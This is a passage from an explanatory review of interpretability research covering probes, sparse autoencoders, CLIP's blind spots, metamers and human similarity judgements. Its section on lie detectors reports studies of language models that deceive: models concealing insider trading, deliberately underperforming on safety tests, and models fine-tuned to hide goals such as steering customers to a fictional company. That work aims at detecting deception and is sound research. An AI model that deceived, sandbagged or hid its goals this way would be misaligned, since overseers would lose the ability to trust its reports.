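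Limited dimensions are a greater threat to fine distinctions. Word2vec with d dimensions keeps only the d strongest patterns, so when there are more distinctions than dimensions, it completely loses the weakest ones, which will mostly be those between narrow categories. A language model might lose distinctions in the same order, though it could also use context to recover some that a fixed word vector lacks.

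The experiments provide little evidence about rare or narrow categories, because their selection rules favour common words. Park and colleagues required each category to have at least 50 vocabulary entries, which excludes most narrow categories. Nava and Wyart used only unambiguous words that are single tokens in Gemma. Sakata and colleagues included many obscure places and people but left out every relation the model got wrong, which probably removed many of the rare subcategories it represents poorly.

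## Probes for closely related concepts: truth, lying, harm and refusal

Researchers can check a probe for birds against WordNet, which lists robins as birds. A probe for lying is harder to check, because the same sentence can be a lie from one language model and an honest answer from another. Probes can often tell lies from honest answers, and harmful requests from requests that a model refuses. But many published lie detectors also respond to other differences between their two sets of training examples, such as whether the model was following instructions.

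### How a probe learns the wrong distinction

A linear probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If every lie comes from a role-play and every honest answer from an ordinary conversation, the labels "lie" and "role-play" apply to exactly the same examples. The probe then relies mostly on whichever property changes the activations more, which is often a coarse one such as topic, tone or genre.

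Suppose activations are at +3 on one axis during role-play and −3 during ordinary conversation. On a second axis, they are at +1 for lies and −1 for honest answers, with noise of 1 on both axes. The best probe for the training data gives the role-play axis three times the weight of the lying axis. The table shows its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random lie above a random honest answer. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe below 0.5 usually scores the lie lower.

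| Test data | Probe trained on these examples | Probe for the lying axis alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in role-play, honest answers in conversation | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Lies and honest answers both in role-play | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Honest answers in role-play, lies in conversation | 0.00 | 0.92 |

New examples from the same source as the training data resemble the first row, so they can't reveal the problem. Near-miss tests resemble the other two rows because they hold the coarse property constant or reverse its link with the fine property.

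In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A sparse autoencoder latent that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, and an ordinary probe trained on the same data was also most active on punctuation.

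Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recount in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that some early truth probes, from 2023, misclassified negated versions of their own training sentences. Researchers later trained truth probes on both affirmative and negated sentences, and the harder tests now involve the context in which a model makes a statement.

### Instructions to be honest or deceptive

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). It is trained on factual statements, each paired with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one, and learns to distinguish which instruction the model received. It ignores the last five tokens of each statement, so it uses only openings such as "The blue whale is the…", before the ending makes the statement true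 or false.

Because both classes contain the same words, the probe can't tell them apart by topic. It reached AUROCs of 0.96–0.999 on strategic deception, including cases where models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests.

The probe also reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the detection threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the detector averages its scores over an answer. Correcting this reduced detection on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. If 1% of answers were lies, a detector with these error rates would catch about 73 of the 100 lies in 10,000 answers and raise 99 false alarms.

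A probe can have this problem despite a high AUROC. A probe for falsification in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. It read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts from Gemini. The probe had no access to Gemini's internal state, so it must have relied on signs in the transcripts.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the instruction method on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets of lies and honest answers. With Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instructions, the probe's AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, but 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374 on a part of the MASK benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they can otherwise state correctly.

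They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the layer. The original instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results.

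Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations nearly always contained something that separated the lies from the honest answers. That something may have differed between datasets, and a probe trained on one dataset can also exploit that dataset's quirks.

### Lies and role-play

A story can contain false sentences without anyone lying. Natarajan and colleagues describe earlier work in which instruction-based probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. In another study, probes of this kind seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

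von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define lying differently. They count a role-played falsehood as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, because users receive the same false information either way. Their dataset has 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

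In the first test, each true answer follows the ordinary assistant prompt and each false one follows a character prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting the character. The near-miss test puts both answers after the character prompt.

Three further tests reverse other correlations. In the likelihood test, wrong answers are rewarded in earlier examples, so the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. In the belief test, the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, but it isn't told to express that belief. In the compliance test, the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it. For example, the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and gives either "(13)" or "[11]".

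The table shows AUROCs for six probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Contrast data used for training | Character only with lies | Character with both | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a reason to be honest or deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
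| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers after the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All five earlier probes in the table rank answers backwards in the compliance test. Models learn to be honest and to follow instructions in the same training, so the two properties usually occur together.

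Von Klinski and colleagues trained their probe on true and false statements, negated statements, and questions the model was told to answer wrongly. The last group separates truth from compliance. The perfect scores on the three reversed tests mainly show that the training data worked as designed. The score of 0.98 on the character test is stronger evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

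However, this probe flags falsehoods in stories as well as in lies, because its definition of lying covers both. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three reversed tests but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt.

### Two labels that always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can produce a probe score far below 0.5, which can look like evidence that a model has hidden or lost the truth. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and flip for a rival.

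With allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either one. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add to 1.

In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained by reward to play the game, the probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. Because the prompt contains the bit, the probe may be detecting a stored copy of the input rather than anything like a belief.

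Retraining a probe for each new prompt can mislead in a similar way. For one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on that prompt and a probe trained on a different one were both perfectly accurate on ally trials. On the same rival trials, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. A probe's score may therefore change because the probe was retrained, not because the model represents the truth differently.

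Jayabahu doesn't show that this explains the 0.374 on MASK. But that score can't establish that Gemma had stopped representing the facts.

### False statements and lies

A false statement is usually defined as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Many tests of lie detectors can't show whether a detector responds to lies or to false statements in general. Cooney and colleagues' prompted test and von Klinski and colleagues' dataset both include only questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie. This shows that the model knows the answer, but it also removes honest mistakes, so every false answer in the test counts as a lie.

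Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned 13 models to each hide a belief. One treats every user as female and uses feminine grammar when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The near misses are honest answers to similar questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age. The researchers checked that the models held the hidden beliefs by looking for them in the models' written reasoning.

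They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Prompted lies: AUROC | Trained lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

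The instruction probe still scored lies above honest answers more often than not (AUROC 0.75), but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary conversations was wrong for these models.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on related models. They trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts, roughly half of which contain a lie. Most of the lies contradict something earlier in the conversation. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens, so it can detect patterns that a linear probe can't.

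The probe was tested on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' work. For each model, it had to distinguish a denial of the model's real goal from a denial of a goal the model didn't have. On a model that steers business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately does badly at maths.

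The selection of examples probably helped the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a separate monitor had flagged based on the model's written reasoning, and honest denials that the monitor had not flagged. The probe also did no better overall than simply asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the question.

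The maths model's false denials may be the closest thing to an honest mistake in these tests, since Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal. When they added an example of its poor performance to the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The probe might therefore be tracking what the model believes rather than whether its statement is false. Using a probe's failure as evidence about belief risks circularity, although they also checked their explanation with a separate tool that describes activations in words.

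### Harmful requests and refused requests

Researchers often look for a "refusal direction" by comparing harmful and harmless requests. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) subtracts the average activations for 450 harmless requests from those for 450 harmful ones. Since chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, the resulting direction could represent harm, refusal or both. The two sets also come from different collections, so their topics and wording may differ.

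Most comparisons use harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it accepts. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) added harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the request, the hidden states for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests, and the hidden states for refused harmless requests were closer to those for accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, both added groups were instead closer to the requests that got the same response, whether acceptance or refusal.

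The directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. By itself, this is weak evidence that the model represents the two concepts separately, because the directions came from different tokens. Zhao and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. They asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

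A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may produce words associated with refusing rather than a decision to decline. The objection weakens their interpretation of the refusal direction but not the evidence that the two directions differ.

A harm detector in Qwen2 correctly identified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The harm direction varied more across types of risk than the refusal direction did. "Harmful" may therefore be a coarse category covering several finer ones that all lead to refusal.

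Harm and refusal are also represented separately in at least one newer reasoning model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS. The average harmful and harmless requests were 5.01 standard deviations apart along the harm direction. If both groups were normally distributed, a threshold halfway between them would misclassify about 0.6% of requests. Across the four models studied, refusal relied on harm in two and on broader moral content in one, while the result for the fourth was unclear.

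A probe for harm could also rely on wording, because harmful requests tend to contain alarming words. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this with harmful and harmless requests matched for wording. A probe that used only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, while a probe on one component of Falcon-Mamba-7B reached 0.99. This shows that the model represents more than alarming words. It doesn't show whether the probe detects harm or refusal, because requests matched for wording can still differ in whether the model refuses them.

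### Sparse autoencoder latents compared with probes

Each SAE latent is supposed to represent one concept, so probes trained on latents might avoid these shortcuts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected up to 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those latents alone. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that used the full activations.

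SAE probes performed best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks. When the method for each task was chosen by validation performance, including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered average performance on new data. SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

They often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. This latent represented a narrower category than its name suggested, which is a different problem from absorption, though absorption can also make a latent miss cases.

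SAE probes looked better when they could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, beating ordinary probes that used only the last token in 19.6% of tasks. That figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from all the tokens.

Latents have the advantage of readable descriptions, which first led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice the full stops in the AI-written texts. One latent for ungrammatical text also did better than an ordinary probe on sentences that a grammar dataset had mislabelled.

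### Strong signals on a few tokens

A probe for a whole text also needs a way to combine the scores of the text's tokens. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that the reliable evidence for a concept is usually concentrated in a few very high scores. In one set of photographs, at most about 40% of the image patches showing a concept scored higher than nearly all the patches in photographs without it. The scores of the rest were hard to distinguish from those of patches without the concept.

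The highest probe scores can distinguish closely related concepts even when lower scores don't. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, probes for "person" and "animal" both gave fairly high scores to the same area, but only the "animal" probe gave any extremely high scores.

Goldberg and colleagues suggest that attention, the operation by which transformers share information between tokens, causes this pattern. In their simplified model, a token with score s_i changes to

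s_i + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where the weights αᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(γ s_i sⱼ) and add up to 1. The constants λ and γ set how strongly the operation acts on the concept. Take a text of 100 tokens in which one token scores 2, another scores 1 and the rest score 0. With both constants at 1, the new scores are 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two has grown by 57%, while the gap between the second token and the rest has grown by only 13%.

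This table compares F1 scores for three ways of using the token scores of probes on Llama 3.2 11B:

| Dataset | Last token | Average of all tokens | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (photographs) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Detection was usually best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of the concept's own token scores exceeded. Lower thresholds caused too many false alarms. The pattern was much weaker for SAE latents, perhaps because their training already pushes most weak activations to zero. Even the best method did poorly on GoEmotions, so using the strongest token doesn't reliably detect every fine distinction.

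Goldberg and colleagues didn't test lies or harmful requests. If the same pattern holds for them, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe may lose useful evidence by averaging over the whole answer. But using the highest score instead wouldn't fix a probe that has learned to detect role-play or compliance, because that score would only show where the signs of role-play or compliance were strongest.

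## Images that models treat as alike and people do not

Researchers can discover which distinctions a model blurs by starting with different images that it represents almost identically, rather than choosing a distinction in advance and probing for it. They either search large collections for such images or create them from scratch. Searches show that CLIP often gives nearly the same vector to photographs that differ in the orientation, number or position of objects. CLIP's vectors still contain some of that detail, but the usual way of matching images with text doesn't use it.

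### Pairs that CLIP places together

CLIP represents a whole image as one vector, and its training pulls that vector towards the vector for the image's caption. Few captions mention which way a dog is facing, so this training does little to make the image's vector encode it. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, two large image collections, for visibly different images that CLIP represents as nearly the same. They computed each image's vector in CLIP and in DINOv2, which learned without captions, and kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They called these *CLIP-blind pairs*.

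DINOv2 gives most pairs of images almost unrelated vectors, so the DINOv2 threshold mainly rules out near-duplicates. The CLIP threshold is stricter, but meeting it doesn't prove that CLIP has lost the difference between two images. Two vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.95 are still √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart, and a probe may be able to use a gap of that size. Similarly, the sexes in BioCLIP 2 became easier to tell apart while moving closer together.

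Tong and colleagues inspected the pairs by eye and wrote questions about the differences, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting benchmark, Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP), has 150 pairs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the multimodal language models tested (those that also accept images), only GPT-4V and Gemini beat guessing, and GPT-4V scored more than 50 percentage points below people.

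GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine kinds of difference. To test image encoders without a language model, the researchers replaced the questions with captions and used 15 pairs of images for each kind. An encoder gets a pair right only if it matches both images to the right captions. Guessing separately for each image would get about 4 of the 15 pairs right. The table shows how many pairs were matched correctly by the CLIP model used to find them and by two larger models of the same type, SigLIP and DFN.

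| Kind of difference | Original CLIP | SigLIP | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Presence of a specific feature | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| State and condition | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Quantity and count | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Position and relation to other things | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Colour and appearance | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Text | 1 | 3 | 2 |
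| Viewpoint and perspective | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| All 135 pairs | 26 | 51 | 53 |

The original CLIP's scores are low partly because the researchers selected pairs that this model represents alike. SigLIP and DFN were not used to select the pairs, so their failures are better evidence of a general weakness. DFN had the highest total of the ten encoders tested, but it did no better than guessing on orientation, specific features, count, position and text.

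Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more training data help with only two of the nine kinds of image pair, colour and state. Scaling up may also help with viewpoint, but there are only 15 pairs of each kind, so a difference of two or three pairs is weak evidence.

Multimodal models built on CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of difference as CLIP did. Across the nine kinds, the scores of two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, had correlations above 0.7 with CLIP's. This is weak evidence that CLIP causes the failures, because some kinds may be harder for every model. Changing the encoder tests this more directly. When Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2's features into LLaVA's image input, LLaVA did better on MMVP, although it followed instructions less well as the share of DINOv2 features grew.

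### Missing from the vector, or only from the match with text

An encoder can fail the caption test even if its image vectors contain the detail. Suppose a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle has the vector (1, 0.3, 0), and a picture with the colours swapped has (1, −0.3, 0). The first number represents the colours and shapes present, and the second represents how they are combined. Suppose the two matching captions have the vectors (1, 0, 0.3) and (1, 0, −0.3). The dot product of either picture with either caption is then 1, so the model can't match captions to pictures better than chance. A probe could still tell the pictures apart by their second number and the captions by their third.

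*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) studied whether CLIP links each attribute to the right object, which is called *binding*. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption for a computer-generated scene of two objects and a caption with the attributes swapped. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and CLIP was right 56% of the time for simple shapes and 50–51% for two sets of animal scenes.

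Linear probes were then trained to predict an attribute of a given object, such as the colour of the cube, from CLIP's image vectors. On combinations not seen in training, the probes were 95–99% accurate, compared with 12% or 25% for guessing. Probes on the caption vectors were at least 99% accurate.

A probe might recover the binding from any vector with enough dimensions, even one that only lists the attributes in the scene. To test this, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probe accuracy fell to 66% for images and 85% for captions. The result for images is therefore more convincing than the one for captions, since a list of attributes is enough to reach much of the caption score.

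The accuracy of probes at recovering binding from images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. In another test, a linear classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. This requires binding, because the scene contains red objects and spheres whether or not it contains a red sphere. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while matching images to captions did no better than chance.

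If the information is present in both sets of vectors but in different directions, a linear map should be able to line them up. In the example with the square and triangle, moving the captions' third coordinate into second place would give a dot product of 1.09 for correct matches and 0.91 for wrong ones. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a single matrix A, so that the score for an image and a caption became

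f_image · A f_text.

Accuracy on the artificial scenes rose to 94–97%. The gains were smaller on photographs. Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on one test of attributes and from 62% to 74% on a test with swapped words. Retraining all of CLIP on similar examples did hardly better, at 71% and 75%. So poor alignment with the text explains part of the failure on photographs, but neither method removes the remaining errors.

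Counting gives a more mixed picture. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models*, tested three sizes of CLIP on artificial scenes, both by matching captions and with linear probes:

| CLIP model | Count: captions | Count: probe | Distance: captions | Distance: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 21% | 24% | 22% | 31% |
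| ViT-L-14 | 19% | 41% | 20% | 23% |
| ViT-L-14, higher resolution | 20% | 53% | 19% | 28% |

In the two larger models, the probe recovers the count much better than caption matching does, but it is still wrong about half the time. It does poorly on distance in all three models. Gong and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP to make the similarities between its image vectors more like those in DINOv2. In ViT-L-14, this raised the probe's accuracy on counts from 41% to 50%, but accuracy with captions rose only from 19% to 21%. The original vectors therefore seem to have held less usable detail than they could have, and adding more did little to improve the match with text.

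In *un2CLIP*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that more accurate reconstruction did not always make a model better at telling similar images apart. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder so that an image generator could reconstruct each photograph more accurately from its vector. This raised CLIP's score on the nine kinds of difference from 26 to 44 of the 135 pairs, although its score on orientation fell from 2 to 0. When they also let the generator change during training, its reconstructions became slightly more accurate, but the score was only 37. They attribute the lower score to the image vectors moving away from the space CLIP shares with its captions.

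The improvement from 26 to 44 pairs came with only a 0.5% drop in reconstruction error. This is another case where an overall measure of reconstruction barely reflects fine distinctions.

The fine-tuned encoder also helped LLaVA-1.5, which answered 47 of the 150 MMVP pairs correctly instead of 37. But a multimodal model can lose a detail after the encoder has captured it. Models such as LLaVA receive a separate vector for each patch rather than CLIP's single vector for the image, so two images in a CLIP-blind pair can still give the language model different inputs.

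In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on these patch vectors and used it to examine two of LLaVA-Next's errors on MMVP. LLaVA-Next answered that a cup held in a mittened hand was on a surface, although latents for gloves were active in the region it was attending to. It answered correctly when the researchers changed the question to ask about "a hand with a mitten". It also answered that an elderly person standing with a walking frame was sitting. Latents for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and removing them changed the answer to "standing".

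The second case is stronger evidence because it changes the activations and keeps the question the same, whereas the new wording in the first case also gave the model a hint. Two examples can't show how common either problem is, but they show that a wrong answer about a CLIP-blind pair doesn't always mean the encoder missed the difference.

### Model metamers

A search can find only pairs of images that are already in the collection. Researchers can instead create a *model metamer*, an image made to match a reference image's activations at a chosen layer of a network. The term comes from the study of human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same. If a layer computed only the sum of two pixels, the images (3, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 0) would be metamers of one another, and their differences would show what the layer ignores.

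For a real network, let f(x) be the activations that the reference image x produces at the chosen layer. The metamer x′ should make the relative error

L = ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

as small as possible. The procedure is much like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

1. Start with an almost uniform grey image containing faint noise.
2. Run it through the network as far as the chosen layer and compute L.
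3. Calculate how L depends on each pixel, and move every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces L.
4. Repeat thousands of times.

If two images produce exactly the same activations at a layer, no probe at that layer or any later one can tell them apart, and the network must give them the same label. An exact match is a stricter condition than a cosine similarity of 0.95. In practice the activations match only approximately, so a small difference can remain.

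Feather and colleagues (2023) showed such images, called metamers, to people. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that recognition dropped sharply for metamers from later layers, and that people often couldn't recognise those from late layers at all. This happened whether or not the networks were trained with labels. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. This suggests that each network ignores some things that the task doesn't require it to ignore, since other networks trained on the same task still depend on them.

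*Adversarial training* made the metamers much more recognisable. Here, an algorithm makes small changes intended to cause errors to the training images, and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. Feather and colleagues suggested that such training might avoid a network's individual quirks altogether.

A network can have unrecognisable metamers and still separate the categories people care about. A late layer might distinguish every breed of dog in ordinary photographs, yet give some patterns of noise the same activations as a beagle. Such a metamer shows that the layer has discarded information people need to recognise a beagle. A CLIP-blind pair, by contrast, consists of two real photographs that a user might well want the model to distinguish.

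Lukas and colleagues tried to remove the quirks of individual networks by making each metamer match several networks at once. Their algorithm adjusts the image for ten steps to match one network, then moves on to the next, for 40,000 steps in total. They measured recognisability by how accurately roughly 25 other networks classified the results. Average accuracy was 48% for metamers from early layers, 55% for middle layers and 42% for late ones. Late-layer metamers had scored below 20% in most of their previous experiments.

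Groups of convolutional networks, with or without adversarial training, produced recognisable metamers even from late layers. Groups of ordinary vision transformers produced metamers that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks classified them poorly.

Lukas and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are closer to human vision, but they tested no human participants. They relied instead on Feather and colleagues' finding that other networks' accuracy predicts people's. This substitute is most likely to fail on the natural-looking images from adversarially trained transformers, because people may recognise a picture that a classifier gets wrong. Matching several networks also adds constraints, so we should expect some improvement. Matching them shows what the networks have in common but doesn't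 make any one of them less likely to blur a distinction.

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, also found that which image differences have little effect on a network depends on its architecture. They used 80 image networks from 15 families to predict brain activity in two visual areas, and made metamers that preserved the predictions of a whole family. On a scale where 1 is the average squared difference between two unrelated images, predictions changed by 0.09 for models in the same family and by 0.41 for models in other families. Image differences that barely change one family's predictions therefore often change another family's predictions more.

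### What current models get wrong

Multimodal models have improved a great deal since the first tests on MMVP, but most of their errors on simple questions are still visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions, 58% of which include an image. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers checked one question in each group to confirm that at least three of four people could answer it. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try.

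Kelly and colleagues used another model, Claude Fable 5.2, to find the causes of the errors. For each question that a model had failed, they gave it the question, any image, the correct answer and one wrong answer. It attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Mistakes about a position, direction or path made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting made up 23%. Orientation, position and count were also among the hardest kinds of difference for the encoders that Tong and colleagues tested.

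A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% to perception. This agreement suggests that the labels are consistent but not necessarily correct, since both judges were given only the answers and not the activations that produced them. The 73% also depends on the choice of questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, and most of these questions include images.

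*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's score depends on which questions are selected. Three people all answered each of its 2,876 visual questions correctly, but the benchmark excludes questions that models answered easily. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.8% on a single try in Kelly and colleagues' test, solved only 65.6% of these with three tries. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions, though some of those are laborious for people too, such as counting 106 rings of the same colour.

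One clue about where models lose the detail is that extra reasoning helped little with images in Kelly and colleagues' tests. They counted how often a model answered all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased this rate from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. The detail may never have reached the language model, in which case reasoning couldn't restore it, or it may have arrived in a form that the language model couldn't use, like the bindings that CLIP's captions fail to match.

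The second clue is that the models answered inconsistently. Roughly half of their shortfall on this measure, across all question types, came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. An image encoder normally produces the same vectors each time it processes the same image, so if a model sometimes answers a visual question correctly, the detail may have passed through the encoder. The correct answers could also be lucky guesses, especially in counting, where 173 of the 303 errors were near misses. A rough signal about the number, like the one Huang and Chang found in their small vision transformer, could produce this mixture of right answers and near misses.

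A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the image encoder or the language model caused the error. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, a jagged speech bubble contains the letters "cirto", and the question asks for the text. GPT-6 Astra and three other models answered "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. The encoder may have blurred the letters, leaving the language model to fill in a likely word, or it may have represented them accurately, and the language model corrected what looked like a spelling mistake. Su and colleagues accept that their checks on the questions don't isolate perception as the cause of an error.

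To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to probe the encoder's output for the letters and then intervene on those activations. Outsiders can't do this for most of the models in these tests, because the developers don't release the weights. But Kimi K2.6, an open model, made the same mistake, so researchers could run both experiments on it.

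## Comparison with human judgements of similarity

While a question about a photograph tests one detail at a time, similarity judgements test how a network arranges everything it recognises, including whether it places a lizard nearer to a dog or to a fern. In similarity tests, standard image networks match human judgements least well on broad relations. Training on a few broad classes improves the match, but the usual measure of this match depends very little on fine distinctions.

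### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three photographs and picks the one that least resembles the other two. The best-known collection of these judgements has about 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. It covers THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object, including gorillas, engines and asparagus. The collection's creators also fitted a vector of 66 numbers to each object to predict people's choices.

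A network can do the same task. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their vectors, and the network's answer is the image left out of the most similar pair. To get probabilities instead of a single answer, researchers use

P(k is the odd one out) ∝ exp(xᵢ · xⱼ),

where i and j are the other two images.

Suppose a network's vectors have two dimensions, one for being an animal and one for a green, leafy texture. A lizard is at (0.5, 1), a fern at (−0.5, 1) and a dog at (0.5, −0.5). The last two columns show what happens after doubling the animal axis and halving the texture axis:

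| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Similarity | Probability | Similarity after rescaling | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fern | Dog | 0.75 | 63% | −0.75 | 15% |
| Lizard and dog | Fern | −0.25 | 23% | 0.88 | 75% |
| Fern and dog | Lizard | −0.75 | 14% | −1.13 | 10% |

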